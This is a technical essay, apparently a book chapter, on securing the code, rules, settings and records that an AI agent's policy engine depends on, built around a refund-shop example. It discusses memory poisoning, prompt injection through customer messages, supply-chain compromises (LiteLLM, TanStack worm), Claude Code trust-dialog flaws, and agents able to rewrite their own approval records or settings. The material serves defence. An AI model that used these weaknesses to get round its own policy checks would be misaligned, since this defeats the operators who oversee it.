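Suppose, for illustration, that six of the shop's dependencies each have a 0.999 chance of being intact and the approval record has a 0.95 chance. The chances of corruption add up to 6 × 0.001 + 0.05 = 0.056, so the chance that all seven are intact lies between 0.944 and 0.950. It is 0.944 if no two dependencies are ever corrupt together, and 0.950 if the other six are corrupt only when the approval record is too.

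| What the shop does | Lowest chance that all are intact | Highest chance |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.944 | 0.950 |
| Makes the other six perfect | 0.950 | 0.950 |
| Raises the approval record to 0.999 | 0.993 | 0.999 |

Perfecting six dependencies gains at most 0.006, while repairing the approval record gains at least 0.043. A shop that spent its whole budget verifying its engine code would hardly improve its refund decisions.

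The weakest link doesn't always dominate like this. With fifty dependencies at 0.999 each, the chance that all are intact could be as low as 0.95, no better than with the one bad approval record. Once the shop has repaired its worst item, it may gain more by removing dependencies than by strengthening them.

These figures cover only tampering and accidental damage, and the lower bound is the minimum chance that neither played a part in the decision. Because of that limited scope, the figures don't measure the chance that the refund is right. A forged approval, for instance, does no harm if the supervisor would have approved that refund anyway.

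### Requiring two approval records to agree

The shop could keep a second approval record somewhere else, instead of repairing the first, and pay only when both agree. A false approval then requires both records to be corrupt. If each has a 0.05 chance of being corrupt and they fail independently, the chance that both are corrupt is 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025, a twentieth of the chance with one record.

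But the records may share a cause of failure, such as a login service that controls access to both. Suppose that with probability 0.02 something corrupts both at once. For each record still to have a total chance of 0.05, its chance of corruption when the shared cause is absent must be (0.05 − 0.02) / 0.98, or about 0.0306. The chance that both are corrupt is then

0.02 + 0.98 × 0.0306² ≈ 0.021

This is more than eight times the independent figure. Nearly all of it comes from the shared cause, so making each record more reliable by itself would hardly help.

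A second record also gives the shop another way to block a valid refund, because the two won't match if either is corrupt.

| Arrangement | Chance that a false approval could pass | Chance that a valid refund could be blocked |
|---|---|---|
| One record | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Two records, independent | 0.0025 | 0.0975 |
| Two records, shared cause of 0.02 | 0.021 | 0.079 |
| Two records that always fail together | 0.05 | 0.05 |

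If blocked refunds are a serious problem, the shop can keep three records and require any two to agree. If the records fail independently, both chances are then about 0.007. The shop would have to maintain three separate systems, and a shared cause of failure would remove the benefit in the same way.

Repairing the single record is better for this shop because it cuts the chance of corruption to 0.001 without blocking more refunds. A second record makes more sense when the shop can't repair the first, for instance because another company runs the system that holds it.

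In *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning*, Louck (2026) applies the same idea to what agents remember. If a payment detail comes from untrusted memory, his monitor allows the payment only when at least two independent trusted sources confirm the detail or the user authorises that exact payment. An internal registry and a bank confirmation count as two sources, but two copies of the same web page count as none, because an attacker can make any number of copies. The operator can require more than two sources, but the system then has to ask for more confirmations.

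Louck checked the scheme with software that explored every reachable state of a small model of it, and found no state in which untrusted memory caused an action without the required confirmation. But such a check assumes that the sources are independent. If the registry copies its account numbers from the same supplier emails that the agent reads, the two will agree on a false number. An operator can look for a shared origin by tracing both sources back, as in the inventory, and seeing whether the traces meet. In the shop, the traces from two supervisors would meet at the order record, so a second signature adds little protection against a false price.

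### Low-integrity inputs may tighten permissions but never loosen them

Some useful information comes from sources that no one can vouch for. A customer's email may mention a stolen card, or the agent may notice that five refunds are going to the same address. The shop can use such information safely if it lets low-integrity inputs tighten permissions but never loosen them.

The reason is simple set arithmetic. Let H be the actions that the engine would allow on its high-integrity inputs alone, and let L be the actions to which the low-integrity inputs raise no objection. The engine allows only what is in both:

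allowed = H ∩ L

Someone who controls the low-integrity inputs can make L as large as they like, but the allowed actions still can't go beyond H. These inputs are therefore not part of the chain that could cause a false allow, though they are still part of the one that could cause a false denial.

The shop can accept a warning about a stolen card from anybody, because the warning can tighten a permission by putting a refund on hold. An approval loosens a permission, so it needs a high-integrity source. If the only evidence for loosening a permission has low integrity, the shop must first raise the evidence's integrity through a certified procedure or independent confirmation.

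This rule can fail because removing a tightening input loosens the permission again. Suppose the shop raises its refund limit to $1,000 because the agent's fraud warnings have worked well. Anyone who can suppress a warning can now get a bad refund through, so the warnings have become a dependency. The rule is safe only if the shop would accept everything in H without any warnings.

Refusing an action can also do harm. If the agent can also freeze a stolen account, a false report that blocks the freeze helps the thief. The shop should therefore let low-integrity inputs block refunds but not protective actions. If a warning sends a refund to a supervisor instead of blocking it, somebody can send hundreds of warnings until the supervisor approves everything without looking.

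Several agent systems apply the rule when one agent hands work to another. In *Language-Based Agent Control*, a parent agent can give a sub-agent a stricter policy than its own but never a looser one. *A Policy Algebra for Trust-Preserving Agentic AI Execution* (Tripathi, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) combines the policies of caller and sub-agent. The combined policy keeps the stricter security profile, allows only the tools that both may use, and sets a budget that can only shrink. In the paper's own evaluation, delegation never loosened a profile, although the system missed about 5% of policy violations.

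The same question arises when a product reads permission rules from several files. According to Anthropic, its coding agent Claude Code first applies rules that deny an action, then rules that ask the user, then rules that allow it. An allow rule in one file therefore can't cancel a deny rule in another. But it can permit an action that no other rule mentions, so a file from an untrusted source could still loosen permissions. Administrators can prevent this with a setting that makes Claude Code ignore permission rules from user, project and local files. This is stricter than the tighten-only rule requires, since it also discards useful denials from those files.

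### Attackers choose their targets

A serious objection to the probabilities in the refund example is that tampering may not happen at a steady rate. A disk has a fairly stable failure rate because its failures don't depend on what it stores, but an attacker looks for the easiest way in. An approval record that anyone could forge may stay intact for three years and then be false every day once somebody discovers the weakness.

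Zhou and colleagues show how much such a frequency can change. Without the low-water-mark rule, all the models they tested resisted all 105 of the benchmark's ordinary attacks, so an operator might have concluded that the chance of a successful attack was close to zero. In the simulated worst case, between 16% and 42% of attacks succeeded against the same models. That worst case is artificial because the researchers forced the agent to obey, but they also cite an automated attacker built by OpenAI that consistently got past the defences of the company's GPT-5.5 model.

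Repairing one dependency can also make the others less likely to stay intact. The calculation that gave at least 0.993 assumed that the other six dependencies would stay at 0.999. But a thief who can no longer forge approvals may tamper with the order record instead, which lowers its chance of being intact. The real gain from a repair will usually be smaller than the calculated one.

Because of this objection, the shop shouldn't tell an auditor that its refunds are 99.3% safe, or use such a figure to compare itself with another company. The objection doesn't affect Biba's levels, which depend on who could alter an item, not on how often anyone does. The bounds also remain valid, because they hold for any set of probabilities, including those that apply once an attacker has chosen a target.

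The shop can therefore do the calculation separately for each kind of attacker it worries about. Against a customer who hides instructions in a message to the agent, it might put the approval record at 0.5 and everything else at 0.999. The chance that all seven are intact is then at most 0.5, and repairing the approval record to 0.999 raises it to at least 0.993. Against a dishonest support worker who can edit prices, it might put the order record at 0.5 instead, in which case improving the approval record cannot raise the chance above 0.5.

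Neither conclusion depends much on the exact figure. If the shop had guessed 0.3 or 0.8 instead of 0.5, it would still have to repair the approval record to stop the customer and the order record to stop the support worker. Accidents are easier to estimate than attacks because the shop can sample old approvals, ask the supervisors which ones they really gave, and count how often the agent mistook a vague reply for consent.

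## Securing the policy engine's code, rules and updates

In the refund inventory, only the reviewer of each release vouches for the policy engine's code. But the reviewer reads source code, while the shop runs a program that a supplier compiled from that source, published and sent over the internet. Someone could change the engine at any of these steps after the review.

Suppose the supplier releases version 4.2 of the engine. On its way to the shop's server, the release goes through five steps:

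| Step | Threat | Practice | What the practice proves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing the source | An engineer adds a hidden exception | A second person reviews every change | Two people accepted this exact version |
| Compiling it | A corrupt compiler or build machine adds code | Independent parties rebuild the program and compare results | The program matches its source, unless all the builders share a fault |
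| Publishing it | A thief uploads his own version | The build platform signs a record of the build | This platform made this file from this source |
| Updating to it | Someone offers an old version with a known flaw | The supplier signs a list of current versions that soon expires | The version was current when the supplier signed the list |
| Loading the rules | A mistake removes a prohibition | The shop tests, reviews, signs and numbers each rule file | The approved rules give the right answers in the tested cases |

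### Thompson's corrupt compiler

A compiler turns source code into a program that a machine can run. *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (Thompson, 1984) showed that a corrupt compiler can defeat any inspection of the source.

Ken Thompson, one of the creators of Unix, altered a C compiler so that whenever it compiled the Unix login program, the program would accept an extra password that he knew. Anyone who read the compiler's source would have noticed the change. But the C compiler is itself written in C and compiles its own new versions, so he added a second change that made it insert both changes whenever it compiled itself. Once this compiler was in use, he could delete both changes from the source, and every later version would still contain them.

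A corrupt compiler could likewise make a policy engine approve one kind of request that it should deny, and a reviewer who read every line of the engine's and compiler's source code would find nothing wrong. Thompson concluded that no amount of checking source code protects against untrusted code. He added that an assembler, a loader or a processor's microcode could carry the same attack, which gets harder to detect at each lower level.

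The lecture's subtitle suggests that it may be more important to trust the people who wrote the software. That is hard for the shop, because its engine may include code by hundreds of strangers.

### Rebuilding the program to check it

David A. Wheeler published a reply to Thompson in 2005, a test known as diverse double-compiling. It needs another compiler from an unrelated source. If A is the compiler under suspicion and B is the other one, the test goes like this:

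1. Compile A's source code with B. The result should behave as A's source says, though its bytes will differ from A's because B generates code in its own way.
2. Use that result to compile A's source code again.
3. Compare the new file with A, bit by bit.

If A was compiled faithfully from its source, the new file should be identical to it. If A contains Thompson's trick, it includes instructions that aren't in the source and that B should not add, so the two files should differ. The test works even if B has other faults, as long as it doesn't contain the same trick. An attacker would therefore have to corrupt both compilers to defeat it. Wheeler later applied the test to GCC, a widely used compiler.

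A mismatch can also have a harmless cause, such as a date that the compiler writes into its output. The test therefore works only for compilers that always produce the same output from the same input.

Reproducible builds apply the same kind of comparison to ordinary programs. A build is reproducible if anyone who has the same source, tools and instructions gets the same file, bit for bit. The supplier, the shop and an outside auditor could each build version 4.2 and compare hashes. If the supplier's build machine has added something, the supplier's hash will differ from the other two. But if all three use the same corrupt compiler, they will produce the same corrupt program and their hashes will match. It takes diverse double-compiling to expose a corrupt compiler.

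### The SLSA levels

Most buyers will never rebuild their policy engine, so they need evidence from the supplier and a way to rate it. The main standard is Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts (SLSA), which an industry group maintains. The current version, 1.2, came out in November 2025 (SLSA, 2025). It has one track for how suppliers build software and a new one for how they manage source code.

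SLSA's *Build* track rates the provenance of a program, which is the record of where it came from and how the supplier made it.

| Build level | What the supplier does | What this protects against |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | Nothing |
| 1 | Publishes a record of the build | Mistakes, such as building from the wrong version |
| 2 | Uses a hosted build platform that writes and signs the record | Tampering after the build |
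| 3 | Uses a hardened platform that keeps builds apart and keeps the signing key away from the build's own steps | Tampering during the build |

A level 1 record is trivial to forge. Protecting the signing key at level 3 matters because a build runs a lot of other people's code. If that code can read the key, it can sign a false record for any file.

Even level 3 depends on the build platform being trustworthy. In the SolarWinds attack, intruders compromised the platform and added malicious code during each build. Higher levels make such an attack harder, but a buyer still has to decide which platforms to trust, because a platform is the root of trust for everything built on it.

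SLSA's *Source* track has four levels. Level 1 requires a version control system. Level 2 adds a history that nobody can rewrite and a record of who changed what. At level 3, the organisation's own rules, such as a required test, apply to every change. At level 4, two trusted people must agree to each change, including any edits the author makes during review.

An organisation may exempt a trusted robot from two-person review, provided that no one person can influence the robot's identity or code. A coding agent that reads messages from strangers shouldn't get this exemption, especially for changes to the policy engine that restrains it, because a message can change what the agent writes even if nobody changes the agent's code.

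### Signing each step

A SLSA build record covers only the build, but the supplier can record the other steps with in-toto, the framework whose record format SLSA recommends. The project's owner signs a plan that lists the steps, who may carry out each one, and which files should pass between them. Whoever carries out a step then signs a record with hashes of its input and output files.

A verifier checks that the right people or machines did each step, and that each step began with the files the previous one produced. Suppose someone swaps a source file after the supplier tests version 4.2 but before the build starts. Testing and building may both run without errors, but the file's hash at the start of the build won't match its hash at the end of testing.

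Some users know in-toto only as a record format and miss this check, which is partly why Aditya Sirish and Tom Hennen from the project wrote an introduction for the SLSA blog in 2023. VirtusLab's *Build Provenance and Attestations*, a handbook chapter on the build tool Bazel, adds that a standard format doesn't produce evidence by itself. Bazel can report what it built, but another system has to establish who ran the build and where the source came from.

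All of these signatures depend on private keys, and a supplier that uses one key for years has to guard it the whole time. Sigstore, a public signing service, avoids this by using keys that last for minutes. According to Tenki, which sells code-review software, a build process on GitHub creates a new key in memory and proves its identity to Sigstore with a token from GitHub. Sigstore then issues a certificate that ties the key to that process and expires after ten minutes. The process signs its record, and a timestamp shows that it did so while the certificate was valid, so the shop can still check the signature months later.

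Sigstore also records signatures in a public log. The supplier can search the log for signatures in its name that it didn't make, though this helps only if someone checks.

GitHub's *actions/attest-build-provenance* (2024) uses Sigstore to sign build records. It is easy to add to a project, but it reaches only build level 2 on its own, according to the blog Engineer in Tokyo. A buyer who sees a valid Sigstore signature therefore can't assume the build meets level 3.

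### What a verifier compares

A signed build record is useful only if someone checks it. Before the first check, the organization must list the build platforms it trusts, with their keys and the highest SLSA level it will trust each one to meet. It must also write down what a proper record for its policy engine looks like. Under SLSA's *Build* guidance on verification, the verifier then compares each new record with these expectations.

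Here is a simplified comparison for two files that both claim to be version 4.2:

| Field | What the shop expects | Official release | Modified copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature | Valid, from a trusted platform | Valid | Valid |
| File hash in the record | Same as the downloaded file | Same | Same |
| Build platform | BuildHost, level 3 | BuildHost, level 3 | BuildHost, level 3 |
| Source repository | supplier/policy-engine | supplier/policy-engine | supplier-dev/policy-engine |
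| Build type | Standard release | Standard release | Standard release |
| Extra build settings | None | None | None |
| Result | | Accept | Reject |

The modified copy has a genuine signature from a platform that the shop trusts. Anyone with an account on that platform could have copied the source, changed it and built it there. The verifier rejects the file only because it came from the wrong repository, so a shop that checked only the signature would have installed it. Similarly, an attacker published a version of the browser extension The Great Suspender that didn't come from its stated source.

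The verifier should also reject any build setting it doesn't recognise, because a setting can change what the program does even when the source is right.

The list of expectations is also a dependency, because anyone who can add "supplier-dev" to it can get the modified copy accepted. The shop could take its expectations from the first version it installs and raise an alarm if later records differ, but this works only if the first version was good. It could instead get them from the supplier over an authenticated channel and have a second person approve any change.

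A verifier that consults the public log also needs a rule for when it can't reach the log. *Verified Builds* warns about tools that let the software through in that case, so that a network fault silently disables the check. Refusing the update, or failing closed, does little harm here because the old engine keeps running and refunds can continue. If the update fixes a serious flaw, though, the shop shouldn't delay it for long.

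### Protecting updates against rollback

The comparison would also accept version 3.9, which the supplier built properly two years ago but which has a now publicly known flaw. Someone who controls a download server could offer 3.9 as the newest version, or hide 4.2 so that the shop stays on 4.1.

The Update Framework, usually called TUF, prevents this by dividing the job of signing among four roles with separate keys:

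- Root keys determine which keys are valid for the other roles. Their owners keep them offline, and the supplier can require several to sign together, such as three out of five.
- Targets keys sign the hashes of the software files.
- Snapshot keys sign a list of the current versions of the other lists, so that nobody can mix old lists with new ones.
- Timestamp keys sign a short statement of which snapshot is the latest. This statement may expire after a day.

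The shop's updater records the version numbers it has received and rejects lower ones. It also rejects expired lists, so an attacker who replays old lists can hide a new release only until those lists expire.

The timestamp key has to be online because it signs so often, which makes it the easiest key to steal. A thief who has only that key can delay news of version 4.2 but can't make the shop install his own program, because he can't sign its hash. If he steals the targets key too, the holders of the root keys can replace both. The drawback is that the supplier has to keep signing, and if its timestamp service breaks down for a week, its customers can't update.

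### Treating rules as code

The supplier's records don't cover the rule file, which the shop writes itself and has to protect in similar ways.

*Shift-Left Governance for AI Agents* (mosiddi, 2026), a post on a Microsoft blog, describes a developer who saves a policy file with a typo that silently disables every deny rule. The agent then runs without protection until someone notices. The example is hypothetical but plausible, because an engine may ignore a heading it doesn't recognise, so a misspelt heading can disable everything beneath it.

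A signature wouldn't catch the error, because the developer who made the mistake would sign the file in good faith and the engine would correctly confirm that nobody had changed the file since.

Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit, the product that *AgentKernel* criticised, has several ways to check policies. One check compares each policy file with a fixed structure and reports missing fields and invalid operators. A stricter one looks for conflicting rules. The toolkit can also run a policy on a sample action and report the decision and the rule that produced it.

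Running sample actions is the most useful of these, because a file can have a perfect structure and still be wrong. If the shop's rule applies to "refunds" but the tool's name is "refund", the rule is valid and never matches anything. The shop should therefore keep a list of actions with known answers:

| Test action | Required answer |
|---|---|
| $150 refund on a $400 order, no approval | Allow |
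| $400 refund on a $400 order, no approval | Deny |
| $400 refund on a $400 order, with the right approval | Allow |
| $400 refund on a $300 order, with the right approval | Deny |

To find out whether its tests are good enough, the shop can delete one deny rule at a time and rerun them. If they all still pass, no test covers that rule. The shop should also rerun the tests whenever it updates the engine, because version 4.2 may interpret the same rule file differently from 4.1.

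The toolkit's checks find policy files by looking for "policy" or a similar string in the name, so they would skip a rule file called refund-limits.yaml. The post's sample workflows also load these checks from the main branch of the toolkit's repository, which Microsoft can change at any time. The toolkit's security audit flags this practice in other people's workflows. The samples are meant as illustrations, but anyone who copies them should replace the branch name with the hash of a particular version.

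After testing, a second person should review the file. A signature is then useful because it shows that the engine has loaded the version that passed. The file also needs a version number, and the engine should refuse any number lower than the highest it has accepted. Otherwise someone could bring back last year's file, which had a $500 limit and still carries a valid signature. If the shop wants the old rules back, it can sign them again under a new number.

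### The LiteLLM compromise

In March 2026, attackers put malicious code into releases of LiteLLM, a gateway that passes requests from a company's software to AI models from many providers. Companies often use such a gateway to enforce access controls and spending limits, so it can be part of the governance layer.

The attackers got in through Trivy, a security tool that LiteLLM used to scan its code without fixing which version it ran. Datadog Security Labs' *LiteLLM and Telnyx compromised on PyPI* (2026) traces the campaign to a compromise of Trivy on 19 March. In *Security Townhall Updates*, LiteLLM's chief executive and technology chief, Dholakia and Jaff (2026), name two further causes: every step of LiteLLM's build process ran in one shared environment, and the long-lived credentials for publishing releases were stored there. The compromised scanner could therefore read those credentials.

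On 24 March someone uploaded two malicious versions of LiteLLM, 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, straight to PyPI, the public registry for Python software. The project's source code remained clean. The company FutureSearch, which says it was the first to report the attack to PyPI, noticed that 1.82.8 had no matching release in LiteLLM's GitHub repository.

LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) says the attack lasted about 40 minutes before PyPI quarantined the packages, but PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives 2 hours and 32 minutes. PyPI's figure is more credible because PyPI carried out the quarantine and received its first report only 1 hour and 19 minutes into the attack.

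In that time users downloaded the malicious versions more than 119,000 times. LiteLLM normally has about 1,700 installs a minute, or around 258,000 over the same period. PyPI concludes that 40% to 50% of installs were set to fetch the newest version.

The malware collected cloud credentials, database passwords and server login keys. According to FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026), it also tried to spread through Kubernetes, a system that runs programs across many machines. There it read every secret it could reach and tried to install a back door on each machine. FutureSearch got the malware when a code editor plugin automatically installed LiteLLM. A FutureSearch engineer noticed it because a bug in the malware crashed the computer.

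These accounts describe stolen credentials and don't mention any altered policy decisions. But a thief with a database password may be able to edit an approval record or an order. A company that ran the malware next to its policy engine therefore had to suspect the engine's records as well.

Several practices would have stopped the attack or limited it:

| Practice | Who would have had to adopt it | Likely effect |
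|---|---|---|
| Fix the scanner to a known good version by its hash | LiteLLM | Keeps the compromised scanner out |
| Run the scanner where it can't read publishing credentials | LiteLLM | Leaves it no publishing credentials to steal |
| Install only listed versions with matching hashes | Users | Keeps the malicious versions out |
| Wait three days before installing a new version | Users | PyPI removes the malicious versions first |
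| Require a build record from LiteLLM's own process | Users or PyPI | Blocks the direct uploads, if LiteLLM already publishes such records |
| Have two people review changes to the source | LiteLLM | None, because the attackers didn't change the source |

Installing only listed versions has the best evidence behind it, because some users were already doing it. LiteLLM's official Docker image, which packages the gateway with everything it needs, uses fixed versions of its dependencies. LiteLLM reports that customers who ran the image weren't affected.

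The list should include hashes as well as version numbers. PyPI points out that a list of versions alone isn't secure, because the files behind a version number can differ. For example, someone with stolen publishing credentials could have added a malicious file to an old, trusted release. PyPI now rejects new files for releases more than 14 days old, according to its announcement, which the programmer Simon Willison quoted in July 2026. PyPI knew of no case where anyone had exploited the gap.

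Waiting three days is easy to set up, but it works only if someone else finds the malware in the meantime. FutureSearch found this malware by accidentally running it. If everyone waited, fewer people would find malware this way, though the researchers who scan new packages for PyPI would still have time to check them. Users also need an exception for urgent security fixes, which two common update tools, Dependabot and Renovate, make by default.

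LiteLLM has since begun to separate its tests, security scans and releases, and to replace its permanent publishing credentials with short-lived ones. It needs both changes, because a compromised scanner that runs in the same environment as the release process may be able to request a short-lived credential and use it immediately.

### Provenance does not prove good behaviour

The main objection to these practices is that provenance proves where a program came from and how its supplier built it, but not that it behaves well. A dishonest supplier could write an engine that always approves refunds to his own card, build it on a level 3 platform and publish a perfect provenance record. An honest supplier could publish an equally perfect record for an engine that contains a careless mistake.

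The SLSA project acknowledges that its levels don't measure code quality, address suppliers who deliberately produce malicious software, or cover a program's dependencies. A policy engine can therefore reach level 3 even if its supplier builds it from components that have no provenance. The project is drafting a separate track for dependencies.

A buyer can check the dependencies one by one, but according to SLSA, nearly everyone will have to make exceptions somewhere. Its example is the chain of earlier compilers used to build a compiler, which is the problem Thompson described.

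The objection is correct, but provenance supplies evidence that tests of behaviour can't. Even if the shop tries a thousand refunds on an engine, the results apply only to the copy it tested, just as a reviewer's approval applies only to the source he read. Provenance connects that source to the finished program, and a hash shows that the copy the shop installs is the one it tested. Without these, the shop could install a bad engine after a good one had passed review and testing.

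The shop therefore shouldn't treat a supplier's SLSA level as evidence that the engine makes good decisions. It should ask for the supplier's test results and the hash of the program that produced them, then run its own list of refunds through the same program.

### Choosing measures for small and large teams

A shop with two or three programmers can start with measures that need no new systems:

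- Keep a list of exact versions and hashes for everything the engine installs, including the dependencies of dependencies.
- Wait three days before installing ordinary updates, with an exception for security fixes.
- Protect every account that can change the engine or its rules with a hardware key or another second factor.
- Write test actions for every deny rule, and refuse any rule file that fails them.
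- Check the supplier's build record, if there is one, against the expected platform and source.

A very small shop may have only one person who understands the rule file, which makes two-person review difficult. Someone from finance can review the table of test actions instead, because they don't need to know programming to see that a $400 refund on a $300 order should fail. This review would miss any rule the table doesn't test, but it is much better than no review.

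A larger team, or any team that publishes software for others, should also keep its release credentials away from tests and scanners, use short-lived credentials and build on a hosted platform that signs its records. It should then require two people to approve each change to the engine or its rules. Build level 3 usually takes significant changes to the build platform. *From 0 to SLSA Level 3*, a talk from the software security organisation OWASP, warns that developers will immediately run into missing records and failed signature checks, and recommends introducing the system one team at a time.

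Microsoft's toolkit follows a similar plan for its checks on developers' machines. The checks only give warnings in the first week and block all violations by the fourth. By the post's estimate, a team can add the toolkit's full set of checks in one or two hours. That seems plausible for installing them, but fixing the problems they find could take much longer.

Independent rebuilds and a full TUF system make sense for a supplier whose engine runs at thousands of companies, because one bad release could affect all of them. Diverse double-compiling is mainly worthwhile for compiler maintainers, since one successful test benefits every program built with that compiler. A shop worried about its refunds will usually gain more by writing ten more test actions.

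## Protecting the runtime artifacts that checks read

The shop can now install a policy engine that matches its source and a rule file that passes its tests. But once the engine starts, it also reads files and records from customers, other companies' tools and the agent's own work. These files and records have different writers and go wrong in different ways, so no single protection fits all of them.

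| Artifact | What a check infers from it | Who can usually write it | How corruption shows | Protection that fits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Settings and startup files | Which rules apply and which commands may run | The user, programs under the user's account, contributors to a project | The file differs from the approved copy | An administrator owns the file, and the harness ignores other copies |
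| Tool descriptions | What kind of action a call is | The tool's supplier | The text changes, or the tool does something it doesn't mention | The shop classifies the tool itself and limits its credentials |
| Memory and retrieved text | Facts that end up in call parameters | The agent and anyone whose text it reads | An entry has no source or contradicts the official record | The harness attaches an integrity label |
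| Identity claims | Whose permissions apply | The agent, if it fills in the field | The claimed name differs from the connection's | The engine takes the name from the connection |
| Session history | What the agent has already done | The harness, and sometimes the agent | A tool's own log lists calls that the history lacks | The enforcement point writes the history |
| Approval records | That a person agreed to this action | The support console and, in the shop, the agent | The approval service has no matching entry | A separate service signs each approval |

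### The agent must not write what governs it

Before any of these protections, the first rule is that the governed process (the running program that the checks restrain) must not be able to write what governs it. The shop broke this rule when it kept approval records in the folder where the agent saves its notes. Storing a hash beside each record wouldn't have helped, because a process that can write the record can write a new hash too.

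Popular agents also break the rule. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) examines four general-purpose agents that run on a user's own machine: OpenClaw, IronClaw, Nanobot and NemoClaw. In all four, the code that controls file access runs with the same privileges as the code that processes incoming text, so anyone who takes over the text processing can get past the file control. This is true even of IronClaw, whose designers made security a main goal, and NemoClaw, which runs an existing agent inside a restricted environment.

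These agents also keep instructions for the model in text files, usually including some security guidance. Pirch and colleagues point out that this guidance works only through the model, so text that the model reads later can override it. A file permission can block the agent from editing its own settings even if the model ignores an instruction not to.

The usual way to apply the rule is to run the agent under its own operating-system account and have another account own the files that hold the rules, settings and approvals. The agent can then read these files but can't change them. Folder permissions matter too, because on Unix-like systems a program that can write to a folder can usually replace a file there even if it can't edit that file.

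If the agent has a tool with wider rights than its own, such as one that deploys code, the shop should treat everything the tool can write as writable by the agent. To test the separation, an engineer can log in with the agent's account and try to make a harmless change to each file on the inventory. The engineer should try each change directly and then through each tool, and every attempt should fail.

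An agent still needs somewhere to keep notes. It can write there freely as long as no check treats the notes as evidence and the harness loads no settings from the same folder.

### Settings that took effect before the user trusted them

Coding agents make this separation harder because teams like to share settings. Claude Code can read a settings file from the project's shared code repository, so that everyone who downloads the project works in the same way. But anyone who can contribute to the repository can write the file.

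Claude Code therefore asks users whether they trust a project when they first open it. In 2025 and 2026, researchers reported flaws in which a project's settings took effect before the user answered or did more than the user had reason to expect. In *Caught in the Hook*, Donenfeld and Vanunu (2026) of the security company Check Point describe the first three flaws in this table and Anthropic's response. The last comes from a public vulnerability record, MITRE's *Claude Code has a Workspace Trust Dialog Bypass via Repo-Controlled Settings File* (2026).

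| Date of fix | What the project could set | What went wrong | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | Commands that run automatically at certain moments | They ran without the separate approval that other commands need | A more explicit warning |
| September 2025 | Advance approval of the project's tool servers | The servers started before the user answered | No server starts until the user approves |
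| December 2025 | The address that receives requests to the model | The user's access key went there before the user answered | No request goes out until the user answers |
| By March 2026 | The permission mode | A permissive mode suppressed the question | Version 2.1.53 |

The flaws with tool servers, addresses and permission modes all arose because Claude Code acted on the project's settings before the user had indicated whether they trusted the project. MITRE classifies the permission-mode flaw as reliance on untrusted inputs in a security decision, and that description would fit the others too.

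The flaw with automatic commands is different because the user had already agreed to trust the project. The question mentioned running files "with your permission", so Donenfeld and Vanunu expected Claude Code to ask again before it ran a command, but it didn't. Anthropic's new warning makes the risk clearer, but it is the weakest of the four fixes because it relies on people reading it. The fixes for tool servers and addresses don't.

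Keys in the same workspace on Anthropic's platform share stored files, so a thief who got a key through one developer's mistake could read, replace or delete files that colleagues had uploaded.

Two more flaws came from what the trust question itself depended on. GitLab's *CVE-2025-65099* (2025) reports that Claude Code started a package manager before the user had answered, and that the package manager could run code selected by the project's settings. According to GitLab's *CVE-2026-40068* (2026), Claude Code relied partly on an unvalidated file inside a folder to decide whether it already trusted that folder. A designer could have found both flaws by tracing the trust question backwards, as the shop traced its refund.

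None of this is evidence of widespread attacks. CISA's assessment of the permission-mode record listed no known exploitation when the record came out in March 2026. But old installations remain a risk. *CVE-2025-59536 Detail*, an entry in the US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD), lists versions before 1.0.111 as able to run a project's code before the user accepts the trust question.

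Harness builders can fix this by deciding whether to trust a project using only files that the user or an administrator owns, and reading the project's files afterwards. Even then, the project's rules should be able to tighten permissions but never loosen them.

Automatic commands don't fit that rule, because a command is a program and can do anything its account allows. Reviewers should read it as carefully as code. Donenfeld and Vanunu argue that they rarely do, because developers think of project settings as background information. Some teams also use automatic commands to block changes to production files. For those teams, the settings file is part of the governance layer, and deleting one of these commands removes a prohibition.

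### The Mini Shai-Hulud worm

Settings can also change after a user has trusted them. In spring 2026, a worm (a program that spreads by copying itself) altered the startup settings of coding agents on developers' machines.

The best-known wave began with TanStack, a family of JavaScript packages. GCVE's *Malware in @tanstack/\* packages exfiltrates cloud credentials, GitHub tokens, and SSH keys* (2026) reproduces GitHub's advisory. On 11 May, an attacker published 84 malicious versions of 42 TanStack packages in about six minutes. The versions went out under TanStack's legitimate publishing identity, and nobody had modified the publishing workflow. The attacker had used weaknesses in the surrounding build automation to reach the build machine and steal its short-lived credential before it expired.

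The worm collected credentials and used them to spread. Expel's *Mini Shai Hulud* counts more than 170 affected packages across PyPI and its JavaScript counterpart, npm. One victim was the company Mistral AI. Its *TanStack supply chain attack affecting Mistral SDK packages* (2026) says that the attack involved one developer's device and led to malicious versions of the company's packages. The JavaScript versions didn't work because they referred to a missing file. On Linux, the Python version searched for credentials as soon as a program loaded it. The registries removed all the malicious versions within a few hours.

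According to Expel, the worm also added entries to the settings of Claude Code and the code editor VS Code, so that it ran again whenever the developer opened either program. VentureBeat reports the same, citing an analysis by the security company Socket. Snyk dates the worm's first use of agent settings to an earlier wave on 29 April. Mistral AI's advisory doesn't mention agent settings, so this account relies on security firms' analyses.

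The firms describe how the worm can survive a restart, and they don't report that it changed any agent's permissions. But a program that can add a startup command to a settings file can usually edit the permission rules in the same file. A company that finds a command added this way should also check every permission rule in the file.

Some large victims reported limited damage. OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026) found no evidence that anyone had accessed user data or altered its software, but the company replaced the certificates that identify its Mac applications. The attack affected two employees' devices, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says no user data was touched in the TanStack npm worm*. Grafana Labs' *Post-incident review for TanStack npm supply chain ransom incident* (2026) concludes that the intruder stayed within the company's GitHub environment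 and didn't reach customers' production systems.

Removing the bad package leaves the altered settings in place. Mistral AI advises victims to stop using the package, clean every machine that installed it and replace every secret that those machines could reach. If a company replaces its secrets before it cleans the machines, the worm can collect the new ones.

Preventing the agent from writing to its settings wouldn't have stopped this worm, because the worm ran from an ordinary package under the developer's account. That account must also be unable to change the settings. An administrator can own the settings file, provided the harness ignores startup commands in any file the developer's account can write. If developers need to edit their own settings, a separate program can compare the file with an approved copy before each start and block the launch if they differ.

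### A signed tool description can still be false

The TanStack packages were harmful but authentic, since they came from TanStack's real publishing process under its real identity. Authenticity concerns only who produced something and whether it has changed since, so a signature cannot establish whether what it says is true.

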